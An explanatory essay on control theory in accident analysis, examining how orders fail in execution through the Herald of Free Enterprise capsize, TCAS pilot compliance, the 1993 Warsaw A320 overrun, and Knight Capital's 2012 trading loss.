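An investigator can separate the reasons an order was not carried out by first asking the person what the order was. Someone who did not receive it cannot answer, and someone who reinterpreted it will describe a different task from the one intended. If the person understood the order, the investigator can ask whether they would have carried it out with more time or help. An officer who would still have left the deck early, because managers praised early sailings, was putting an early departure ahead of the order.

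On the Herald, lack of time is hard to separate from the effect of a stronger order. The ship had already left late, and three minutes became an impossible demand only because the company wanted the officer on the bridge and the ship away from the berth. Having officers read the order back would have helped little, because an officer could have repeated "secure when leaving port" word for word and still understood it in the customary way.

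Stanley's failure to hear the call was the most immediate of the four reasons. If he had woken, he would presumably have closed the doors as usual, and the officers' interpretation of the instruction would have done no harm that day. The other three explain how his sleeping through the call could lead to the ship sinking.

### Individuals, the company and Rasmussen's reading

The court found that serious negligence by Lewry, Sabel and Stanley had contributed to the capsize, as had the fault of the owners, Townsend Car Ferries. It suspended Lewry's certificate for one year and Sabel's for two, and called Sabel's failure the most immediate of the faults. It left the company to decide whether to discipline Stanley, and recorded that he had gone back into the wreck to rescue passengers until cold and loss of blood overcame him.

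The court placed the underlying faults higher up in the company. It found that the directors had not considered what orders were needed to keep their ships safe, and that the company was infected "from top to bottom" with "the disease of sloppiness". At a meeting in March 1986, a director said he preferred to let senior officers' roles evolve rather than define them. When the court asked who was responsible for drafting orders properly, the company's lawyer answered that nobody was, though somebody should have been.

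The company's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions, including one in October 1983 when the assistant bosun of a sister ship had apparently fallen asleep. Management knew of some of these cases but did not tell the other masters. Lewry said he would have required a report on the doors if he had known about the earlier cases.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose work Leveson drew on for STAMP, used the accident as an example in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pointed out that different people decided the design of the ship and the harbour, the handling of cargo and passengers, the timetable and the vessel's operation. Each adapted to the pressures of their own work, usually to save time or money, and could not see how their choices combined with everyone else's. Over time, such adaptations reduce the margin of safety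 until an ordinary lapse can cause an accident. On this view, if that particular lapse had been prevented, a later one would probably have caused an accident anyway.

Many of the court's facts fit this reading. Filling the ballast tanks let vehicles reach the upper deck from a ramp built for a different kind of ship. Calling the crew early saved a few minutes, and relying on the assistant bosun to close the doors worked on almost every crossing. Each choice was sensible for the people who made it.

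Rasmussen's account explains the managers' conduct less well. The 1982 letter described the conflict between the officers' duties, and the earlier sailings with open doors showed the danger. Nobody needed to understand the whole system to see that a ferry should not leave with its doors open. The managers were at fault for not acting on what they had been told, which is closer to the court's view than to Rasmussen's.

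### Inadequate execution or an inadequate order?

Taken alone, the instruction of July 1984 appears to pass both parts of the test for inadequate execution. It was appropriate for an officer to make sure that the doors were secure, and the court found that enforcing the instruction would have saved the ship. Its unclear wording counts against it, but Leveson's communication flaws include orders whose meaning changes as they are passed on.

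This conclusion changes when all the company's orders are considered together. The loading officer had to see to the doors, be on the bridge and help the ship leave early, and the company had not told him which duty came first. He could carry out any one of these orders, but not all of them. Issuing incompatible orders is an error by the controller and belongs among STAMP's wrong control actions. The standing order that let masters take silence to mean all was well was also inadequate, at least as they understood it.

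The officers on these ferries had regularly disregarded their instruction. Over time, a controller should discover that its order has no effect and change it. The company did not, and that was a failure of control ashore, whereas a single misreading can reasonably be treated as a fault in execution. At the company's level, the Herald is therefore mainly a case of inadequate orders, although the failure to close the doors on 6 March was one of execution. Disciplining the three crew members would have left the next crew with the same conflicting duties.

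### Door indicators and new rules

The company fitted indicator lights to its other ships within days. Parliament then passed the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, and the transport secretary counted eight sets of regulations after the inquiry (Hansard, 1990). The investigation also led to the creation of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

BTW Media lists duties to close the doors at the berth and to report positively that they are closed, along with indicators on the bridge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, later required fail-safe door indicators, so that a broken circuit does not produce a false "closed" signal. Like positive reporting, this prevents the bridge crew from taking missing information to mean that the doors are closed.

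While these measures deal with one hazard, the International Safety Management (ISM) Code addresses how companies give orders in general. Sharma traces the initiative for the Code to the inquiry's criticism of the ferry company's managers, and notes that IMO negotiators were at first sceptical and disagreed about the approach. IMO adopted the Code in 1993 and dates its mandatory use from 1998.

The Code requires each company to write and run a safety management system. The company must define who is responsible for what, and appoint a designated person ashore who links the ships with top management. The country where a ship is registered must check the system, usually through a private organisation that audits both company and ship. Port inspectors also carry out checks. The Code sets goals and lets each company choose its own procedures, because a tanker and a passenger ferry face different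 risks.

### Has the Code changed practice aboard?

IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), by four outside experts, gives mixed evidence. The world fleet lost about 200 ships of over 100 gross tons a year three decades ago and 26 in 2023. But reported serious casualties, which include groundings, fires and machinery failures, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. Neither trend isolates the effect of the Code, because ships and navigation equipment changed over the same years. Researchers also have few comparable ships without the Code, because it became mandatory for the rest of the merchant fleet in 2002.

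Most of the groups the experts interviewed said the Code had raised safety standards, and some also mentioned better communication between ship and shore. In an earlier survey of Finnish companies and seafarers, most participants also valued the Code, but many described manuals that did not match the work aboard. IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005) had already reported the burden of paperwork but made no concrete recommendations about it.

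Research aboard ships supports the complaint. The IMO study describes Bhattacharya's interviews with managers and crews at two tanker companies. The managers thought their safety systems were robust, but the seafarers found the procedures too generic and credited their own experience for keeping them safe. Vandeskog spent time on eight ships over two and a half years and found that most of the seafarers who took part had a negative view of their safety system. Opinions alone cannot show whether a procedure works, but other studies the experts reviewed found that crews' records of working and resting hours were widely falsified, so an auditor who checks those records may find full compliance on a ship with an exhausted crew.

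The experts also examined 65 accident investigation reports and found that the safety management system had contributed to 53 of the accidents. The following counts overlap, since one accident could have several faults:

- Individuals had not followed written procedures in 26 cases.
- The system was incomplete in 20.
- Written procedures were missing in 11.
- The organisation itself did not follow its system in 12. An example would be a ship whose rules require a constant lookout on the bridge, although everyone up to company management accepts that there is none.

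The last group most resembles the Herald's instruction about the doors. In these figures, poor execution and inadequate orders both remain common among ships that have accidents. The sample contains only accidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how common either problem is on ships that sail safely.

Audits should reveal such gaps. The experts judged that an inspection could have found the deficiency in 37 of the 65 cases and might have found it in 13 more, though they already knew what had gone wrong. Other evidence suggests that checks are uneven. Between 2019 and 2023, one certifying organisation found faults in about 9 per cent of its audits and another in 45 to 50 per cent. The two may have audited different kinds of ships, but a fivefold difference makes it doubtful that they applied the same standard.

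Port inspection results from the Asia-Pacific region are also hard to interpret. The number of inspections that found faults under the Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, but inspectors detained 37.6 per cent of the ships concerned, up from 24.8 per cent. Companies may have corrected their minor faults, or inspectors may have begun to record only the serious ones. The experts recommended more consistent recording.

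On this evidence, the Code has made companies ashore answerable for safety in a way that Townsend's directors were not, but its effect on daily work aboard is much less certain. Paperwork has not replaced practice everywhere. A study of 163 Greek companies found that those also holding a quality-management certificate performed better, though well-run companies may be more likely to seek one.

The experts recommended involving seafarers in writing and reviewing procedures, testing whether people can use them, and watching crews carry out drills during audits. Auditors who watch a drill can see whether the crew carries out a procedure, which they cannot learn from the manual alone. Cayman Registry's *ISM Safety Mangement System Reviews* (2026) criticises companies for submitting manuals with "vague, aspirational, mirrored statements" in place of clear processes. A company that copies a requirement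 from the Code into its manual still has to decide who will carry it out, when and with what help.

IMO's safety committee agreed in June 2025 to revise the guidelines on implementing the Code for both governments and companies (IMO, *MSC 110th session*). An IMO sub-committee began the work in July 2026. ABS (2026), an American ship-classification society, expects draft amendments for the sub-committee's session in summer 2027, whereas DNV expects them to be considered one session later (*IMO III 12*).

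## When the actuator makes its own decisions

Many orders go to lower-level controllers, which are people or programs that, unlike a valve, decide how to carry them out. The Herald's officers did this with the order about the bow doors.

### One fault seen from two levels

As Leveson points out, an actuator that makes its own decisions can go wrong in all the ways that controllers do. A failure to carry out a higher-level controller's decision may therefore be the result of a wrong decision by the actuator.

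The main actuator in TCAS II, a collision-warning system, is the pilot. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, analyses the pilot in much the same way as the software. The pilot may do nothing, choose a manoeuvre that does not avoid the other aircraft, cause a near miss that would not otherwise have happened, act too late, or stop too soon.

This invites the objection that inadequate execution is not a real class of flaw, and that the label only marks where the investigator stopped looking. An investigator can trace a failed order from the tower to the captain and from the captain to the automation, and at each step reclassify the failure as somebody's wrong decision. Only hardware failures then remain, and even a jammed valve may be traced to a designer who chose tight clearances.

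Both descriptions are useful because they identify changes that different levels can make. The upper level cannot make the lower level's decisions, but it can change the wording of the order, the channel, the time allowed and the check on the result. The lower level can correct its own model and procedures. For Tenerife, the upper-level description leads to clearer phrases, and the lower-level description leads to changes in how crews train and challenge one another. The upper-level description also rules out some remedies, such as teaching controllers to make better decisions, because the tower's decisions about KLM were sound.

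When an actuator makes its own decisions, whether a failure counts as inadequate execution depends on the order and the level of the control structure being analysed. A count of execution failures therefore means little unless the analyst states the level, and two analysts working at different levels can classify the same accident differently and both be right. Managers can also abuse the term by describing every accident as poor execution, so that they never have to examine their own orders.

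### Control is not obedience

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience, and add that a lower level may have good reason to disregard an order when obeying it would cause an unforeseen loss. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, who must generally follow its instructions. But pilots have the final say over their own aircraft and may disobey when the safety of the flight requires it. This does not put them in control of the airspace, because they cannot give orders to air traffic control and do not manage the other flights.

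A refusal is therefore not always a failure. If a controller mistakenly clears a crew to descend towards a mountain and the crew climbs instead, the order fails the first question of the membership test, and the crew's disobedience has prevented an accident. But it is hard for the crew to judge at the time, perhaps in cloud, whether the controller is wrong or they are.

### How much of an order survives

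Social scientists asked decades before STAMP what happens to an order when every level of a hierarchy interprets it. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a model to explain why firms do not grow forever. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people copied a drawing in turn, each seeing only the previous copy, and an owl became a cat after 18 copies.

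If each level passes on a fraction *a* of the intent it receives, *n* levels pass on *a*ⁿ. With *a* at 0.9, five levels pass on 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so about two-fifths of the original intent is lost even though each level loses only a tenth of what it receives. In Williamson's model of the firm, each extra level of managers multiplies the useful work per worker by *a* while the worker's wage stays the same, so growth eventually stops being profitable.

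Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar result in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. The participants broadly agreed on the aim, yet the programme produced far fewer jobs than planned. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each has an independent chance *p* of being reached, the chance of reaching them all is *p*⁷⁰, which is about 49 per cent when *p* is 0.99 and about 3 per cent when *p* is 0.95.

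Williamson's *a* measures how much of an order's content gets through, whereas *p* is the chance that a step happens at all. Both models assume that the steps are independent, that each step can only lose something, and that nobody goes back to repair the loss. The multiplication misleads when these assumptions fail:

- **People try again.** The political scientist Elinor Bowen made this point about Pressman and Wildavsky's model in 1982. With two independent attempts at each agreement, a chance of 0.95 becomes 0.9975, and the chance of reaching all 70 rises from 3 to 84 per cent.
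- **The steps depend on one another.** If 69 offices simply follow the lead of the first, the chance of success is 95 per cent.
- **Somebody checks.** If feedback recovers half of what each level loses, *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and five levels leave 0.77.
- **Lower levels add something.** A foreman who knows the machine may improve on the order, which a fraction below one cannot represent.

A single fraction also doesn't show which part of the order was lost. At Haneda, the coast guard captain repeated most of the instruction but left out "holding point", the part meant to keep the aircraft off the runway.

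The figures 0.9 and 0.95 are illustrative, not measured, so neither model can predict whether a particular order will get through. The models are more useful for comparing remedies. For example, removing one of five levels helps about as much as raising the share that every level passes on from 0.90 to 0.92.

### The pilot as the software's actuator

TCAS has a very short chain of command, but it ends with a person. When the software calculates that two aircraft may collide, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", and the pilot carries it out. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

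The designers had to assume how a pilot would respond. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the standard assumption that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25*g*. If the advisory later changes, the assumed delay falls to 2.5 seconds. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the assumed acceleration rises to 0.35*g* if the new advisory reverses the direction or requires a faster climb or descent.

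Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. At 0.25*g* its vertical speed changes by about 483 feet per minute every second, so it needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate, or 8.1 seconds including the 5 seconds assumed for the pilot's reaction. It then descends 25 feet every second. A pilot who reacts 5 seconds later than assumed loses 125 feet of separation. A pilot who reacts on time but settles at half the required rate loses 12.5 feet each second after that, or 250 feet in 20 seconds.

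Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, compared these assumptions with a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and scored them in two ways. The strict method tests whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. The lenient method allows for the 5-second reaction and the limit on acceleration, so it does not penalise a pilot who could not have reached that speed yet.

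| Time after the advisory | Followed, strict method | Followed, lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% |

For advisories to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33 per cent by either method. Pilots complied more often when the advisory matched the direction they were already going. Radar evidence is limited because radar updates only every 4 seconds and estimates vertical speed imperfectly. Still, monitoring in the United States also found that pilots did not follow many advisories. One estimate put compliance at 41 per cent for climbs and 59 per cent for descents.

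Data from aircraft may provide newer and better figures. The *Annual Safety Report* for 2025 from IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes how EUROCONTROL and three airlines built the lenient method into a platform on which airlines share flight data. The report gives no compliance rate, so the 2022 figures are still more informative. Most ignored advisories end harmlessly, and the report counts only three mid-air collisions in the ten years to 2025.

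Pilots report far fewer lapses. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, run with IATA, in which pilots said they had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The gap may be largely due to different definitions of following an advisory. By the lenient method, another 28 to 31 per cent of the pilots on radar moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. If those pilots would say they had followed the advisory, the share who had not is 14 to 18 per cent, close to the survey's figure. The typical failure would then be a weak response, and refusal would be much rarer.

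### When the pilot can see the other aircraft

The main reason pilots in the survey gave for not following an advisory was that they had the other aircraft in sight (45 per cent of cases). Leveson and Thomas allow for this kind of discretion, and it is often harmless. In American radar data, about half of all advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

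A pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what the other crew's collision avoidance system (TCAS) has advised. TCAS issues advisories in matched pairs, so each crew's safety depends partly on the other crew following its advisory. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Leveson points out that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

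*Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss civil aviation office (BAZL), states that pilots must now follow an advisory at once, even against air traffic control. IATA adds that they must immediately tell the controller if this takes them away from their clearance, which gives the controller the feedback needed to stop issuing contrary orders.

The rule has no effect when the equipment is not working. In two weeks of European airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found TCAS out of action on 1.4 per cent of flights. On another 0.6 per cent, it was in a mode that shows nearby traffic and gives warnings but no advisories. They attributed this mostly to crews selecting the wrong setting.

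Training seems to help when the equipment works. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs, although on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. EUROCONTROL recommends simulator sessions in which the advisory comes without warning.

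Another option is to automate the pilot's response. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilots' displays. In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, an automatic response raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which an aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. Leveson had warned of such trade-offs in her analysis of TCAS. Automating the manoeuvre prevents the pilot from stopping too soon, but it makes the software more complex, and the same error could occur there.

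### Warsaw, 1993: software that did not register a landing

When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, the pilots gave the right command, but the software that should have carried it out kept the braking aids locked for nine seconds.

Thrust reversers turn engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft on the ground. In 1991 one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. Aircraft software therefore prevents pilots from using the reversers until it registers a landing. On the A320 this required a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg. The spoilers are panels on top of the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. They could deploy only with the same load or with the wheels turning at more than 72 knots. The pilots could not override these conditions.

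The crew had been warned of shifting winds and expected a crosswind from the right, so they came in fast and with the right wing low. But the wind had swung behind them. According to the 1994 report by Poland's accident investigators, the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the left landing gear carried no weight, and the right wheels were skimming over water and turning too slowly. The spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but they could not rise until the wheels were carrying weight or turning fast enough.

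Once the left wheels touched, the spoilers and reversers began to deploy, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The pilots' command seems to pass the membership test, because earlier braking would probably have saved the aircraft. If it was travelling at 140 to 170 knots when the left wheels touched, it needed roughly another 300 to 450 metres to stop at the rate it slowed afterwards. It had covered about 750 metres while the software kept the aids locked, though standing water would have weakened the wheel brakes at first.

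The investigators concluded that the crew's decisions about the wind were the main cause and that the design of the braking logic affected the crew's actions. Both findings hold, at different levels. At the cockpit level, the aircraft did not carry out a correct command. At the software level, the rule "no reversers in the air" was sound, but the program's model of the aircraft was wrong because it counted the aircraft as landed only under a load that a real landing did not produce.

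By most accounts, Airbus afterwards lowered the required load to about 2 tonnes on each leg. On later A320s, the spoilers also rise partway when only one leg is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. This reduces lift and helps the other leg settle, so the spoilers can then extend fully.

Leveson and Thomas describe the same underlying problem in a 2012 accident at Moscow. A Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind, so its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power. The reversers stayed shut but the engine power increased, so the aircraft accelerated forwards and eventually hit a highway embankment. Carrying out half of the command was worse than holding back all of it, as the software had done at Warsaw.

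### When discretion below makes a system safer

Whether a lower level should be able to refuse orders depends on how often the orders are wrong and how well the lower level can tell. Let *b* be the share of orders that are wrong, *r*₁ the chance that the lower level refuses a wrong order, and *r*₂ the chance that it refuses a right one. If carrying out a wrong order does harm *H*₁ and refusing a right one does harm *H*₂, discretion reduces the total harm when

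*b* · *r*₁ · *H*₁ > (1 − *b*) · *r*₂ · *H*₂

Suppose one order in a hundred is wrong, and the lower level refuses 90 per cent of the wrong orders and 5 per cent of the right ones. If obeying a wrong order and refusing a right one are equally harmful, discretion prevents 0.009 units of harm per order and causes 0.0495, more than five times as much. If obeying a wrong order is ten times as harmful as refusing a right one, the harm prevented rises to 0.09 and discretion is worth having. When orders are usually right, discretion is worth having only if the lower level is a very good judge or the rare wrong order is very harmful.

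The lock on the reversers meets this standard on average, since using them in flight could kill everyone on board and the lock seldom interferes with a normal landing. But it was most likely to block a correct command on a wet runway in a crosswind, where blocking a command late also does the most harm.

Discretion is safest where the lower level knows something that the level above could not learn in time. A crew that sees a truck on the runway should not wait for the tower to see it. It is much riskier to allow discretion where safety depends on several parties coordinating their actions, as when two crews follow paired advisories. Discretion also requires the lower level to share the purpose of the order, which is less certain when, for example, a company interprets its own AI safety rules under commercial pressure. Whoever departs from an order must report it, or the level above will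 keep issuing orders for a situation that no longer exists.

### Making an order hard to misread

Lower levels will interpret orders whether or not they have permission. The level above can leave less room for a harmful interpretation by stating the order's purpose, attaching a condition that people can check, and providing the means to carry the order out.

The Chernobyl operators' rule set a checkable minimum of 15 control rods, but they could not get the current figure quickly and did not know that the shutdown button depended on meeting the minimum. If they had known the rule's purpose, they would have understood that they should not go below the minimum to finish a test.

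A purpose alone is too loose an instruction, because people under pressure can persuade themselves that almost anything serves it. A condition specifies what counts as compliance. For example, a TCAS advisory marks the required vertical speed in green on an instrument, so the pilot can see at a glance whether the aircraft is complying. But a condition only approximates the purpose, and at Warsaw the two did not match. A person who knows the purpose may notice such a mismatch, but software like that at Warsaw checks only the condition, so its designers have to look for mismatches beforehand by testing unusual landings as well as normal ones.

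Pilots know what an advisory is for, can see whether they are complying and have the controls in their hands, yet about half of the responses recorded by European radar did not meet the advisory's requirements. People who must carry out orders therefore also need practice, since a pilot may fly for years without receiving an advisory and then have five seconds to begin responding.

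## Knight Capital, 2012: trading software that behaved differently than its controllers assumed

The braking software at Warsaw did what its designers had specified, but on 1 August 2012 the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital traded with a program that its staff believed they had replaced. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to trades in more than 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

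### From a customer's order to a trade

When a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares, no single exchange may have that many on offer at a good price, so the broker's software splits the order, perhaps into five purchases of 100. Knight did this with a routing program called SMARS, which handled roughly 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. Other parts of Knight's system passed the customer's order, known as the parent order, to SMARS, which sent smaller child orders to the exchanges.

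If the parent order is for *Q* shares and the exchanges have filled *F* of them, the router should send another child order only while *F* is less than *Q*. In the control loop, the parent order is the control action, the router is the actuator, and the reports of filled orders are feedback. The safety constraint is that Knight must never buy or sell more shares than the parent order requires.

### How a retired function stayed ready to run

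SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which started when an order carried a certain flag (a marker set to yes or no). A counter added up the shares filled and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the unused code, known as dead code, on the servers, where the flag could still start it.

In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it. This left nothing to stop Power Peg. Knight had no plans to use Power Peg again, so it did not retest the function.

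In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme for retail customers' orders. Knight wrote code to handle these orders and reused the old Power Peg flag to mark them. The new code was supposed to replace the Power Peg code, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function.

Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server therefore still had Power Peg and lacked the new function.

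This omission was dangerous because Knight had reused a flag, which started the wrong function on the eighth server. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the server would presumably not have recognised it, and some customers' orders might not have gone through the new programme.

### One order on two servers

Take a parent order for 500 shares with the flag set to "yes", and suppose that each child order is for 100 shares. (The average trade that morning was about 99 shares.)

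| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Server with the new code | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | Sends another | Sends another |
| 5 | 500 | Stops | Sends another |
| 6 | 600 | | Sends another |
| 18,900 | 1,890,000 | | Still sending |

On the eighth server, *F* in effect stayed at zero, so the router always had 500 shares left to buy. This is like the water tank's pump running at full speed after the water reaches the mark. The last row is close to the real average, since the 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 each. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

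Customers had ordered only a tiny fraction of these shares, and Knight was left with the rest. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Heavy buying usually raises a price and heavy selling lowers it, so Knight was probably making its own trades more expensive.

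### Warnings and a limit that limited nothing

The first signs of trouble were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of staff between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. The system was reacting to orders that some customers had sent for early trading, and each e-mail mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. The SEC considered them a chance to find the fault in time. That is probably right, though a hurried reader could have taken "Power Peg disabled" to mean that the old function was safely off.

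When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected such trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. In 45 minutes Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Even at a tenth of that rate it would have taken about eight seconds, too little time for a person to notice the problem, find the cause and stop it.

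Knight had set a $2 million limit, but the limit had no enforcement point, meaning that no program checked new orders against it and blocked those that would exceed it.

### Why the repair spread the fault

Knight's technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response when a system fails just after an update, because the system worked before the change.

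What a server did depended on both the code and the flag:

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New | Normal trading | New function, which works |
| Old | Normal trading | Power Peg, which does not stop |

The old code had been safe for years because no orders arrived with the flag set. By the morning of 1 August such orders were arriving, and removing the new code did not stop them. If the eight servers shared these orders equally, the attempted repair raised the proportion that started Power Peg from one in eight to all of them. The SEC gives neither the time of the repair nor the number of orders it affected, so the repair's share of the loss is unknown.

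The technicians evidently thought the new code was at fault and the old code was safe. Given that belief, removing the new code was the right response, but doing it more thoroughly would have spread the fault faster. Pilots who pressed harder on a reversed 737 rudder pedal were in a similar position. Blocking every order that carried the flag, or disconnecting SMARS from the market, would have worked without a correct diagnosis of the code. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system.

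### Which parts were failures of execution

The customers' orders fit the category of inadequate execution because they were appropriate, and Knight would have had no loss if the router had filled them and stopped. The instruction to install the new code also fits, since the seven servers that received the code worked correctly. The other elements fit less clearly.

| Element | Class |
|---|---|
| The new code did not reach the eighth server | Control path flaw |
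| The flag had one meaning to the sender and another on the eighth server | Control path flaw (communication) |
| Power Peg kept trading after the order was complete | Actuator flaw |
| The count of filled shares did not reach SMARS | Missing feedback |
| Nobody had the job of reading the e-mails | Inadequate feedback |
| The monitoring screen fell behind | Feedback delay |
| Managers did not require a second check of the installation | Wrong control action (none given) |
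| Technicians removed the new code from seven servers | Wrong control action |

One could also call the missed server an actuator flaw, though the remedy is the same. In that reading, the technician is the actuator, who updated only seven of the eight servers.

Most of the 45 minutes passed before anyone gave an effective order, while staff tried to find out what was wrong and attempted repairs. Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that a command to stop took long to work, so the delay was mostly not a time lag in execution.

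### What the Commission found

The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to control the risks of that access. Knight was the first firm to face enforcement under the rule. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The SEC found that Knight had several controls in the systems that passed orders to SMARS but too few between SMARS and the market. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. One control kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best price on the market, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening for use in the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that could automatically block orders, although some strategies of one trading group had automatic shutdowns.

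Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that brought the case, raised this question of "what would happen if the component malfunctions" in the SEC's announcement (2013).

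An accident in October 2011 could have prompted Knight to ask whether any of its systems could send bad orders. A trading desk kept using data from a weekend test when real trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that desk's system but did not ask the same question about its other systems.

### Checking installations and deleting old code

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident. A second technician would probably have found the missing code, unless both worked from a list that omitted the eighth server. A program that checks the version running on every server, and blocks trading if the versions differ, would rely less on people but would still need a complete list of servers.

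Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have given broader protection, because the flag would have had no old function to start. The missed server and the later removal of the new code would then probably have done little harm. Deleting code is also risky, because other programs may rely on part of it, as one came to rely on Power Peg's counter. Firms therefore have to test the system afterward, as Knight should have done after moving the counter. Old code has caused similar trouble in an AI product.

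Installation practice appears to have improved, at least among specialist firms. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and are supervised by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The firms introduced new trading programs slowly and in phases, and some first sent small pilot trades and studied the results, but some still had no formal written procedure for installations. Knight had also installed its code in phases, but phasing helps only if somebody checks each phase before the next begins.

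### Limits outside the trading program

A limit placed between the router and the market does not depend on the router working properly. In the worked example, a check that compared shares bought with shares ordered would have blocked the sixth child order. A firm-wide limit on money at risk would have taken effect later but would also have caught faults nobody had foreseen. All ten firms in the FCA review had adequate controls for checking orders before they were sent, and many placed these controls where they could block any order that broke a limit from leaving the firm.

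An error at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows how much depends on where a firm sets such limits. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. The mistake was in the order rather than its execution, but it tested the same kind of limit. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let the remaining $189 billion reach a trading program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order.

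The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, explains why so much of the order got through. Citigroup had no limit on the total value of a basket, although its equivalent desk in New York had one. It did have a limit on each stock, but this was set at $2 billion and only later cut to $250 million. The order set off 711 alerts, including 65 for blocks that the trader could not override. The trader could dismiss the rest without reading them, and the window displayed only 18 lines at a time. Staff covering for an absent monitoring team did not react to another 284 alerts.

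The trader took about 15 minutes to cancel the order. In that time the program sold less than 1 per cent of what it had received, because its designers built it to spread sales over the day. This slow pace limited the damage when the monitoring had failed, whereas Knight's router had no such limit.

A limit can also fail as an actuator. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose software was supposed to pause any order larger than 40 per cent of a stock's average daily trading. The check did not apply to orders that stayed inside the firm, and a coding error labelled one trading strategy as internal when it was sending orders to public exchanges. In January 2023 the software failed to pause an order for 384 per cent of a stock's daily average, and the price fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute. The limit was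 outside the strategy but depended on the firm's software labelling the strategy correctly. A check on every order just before it reached the market would not have needed the label.

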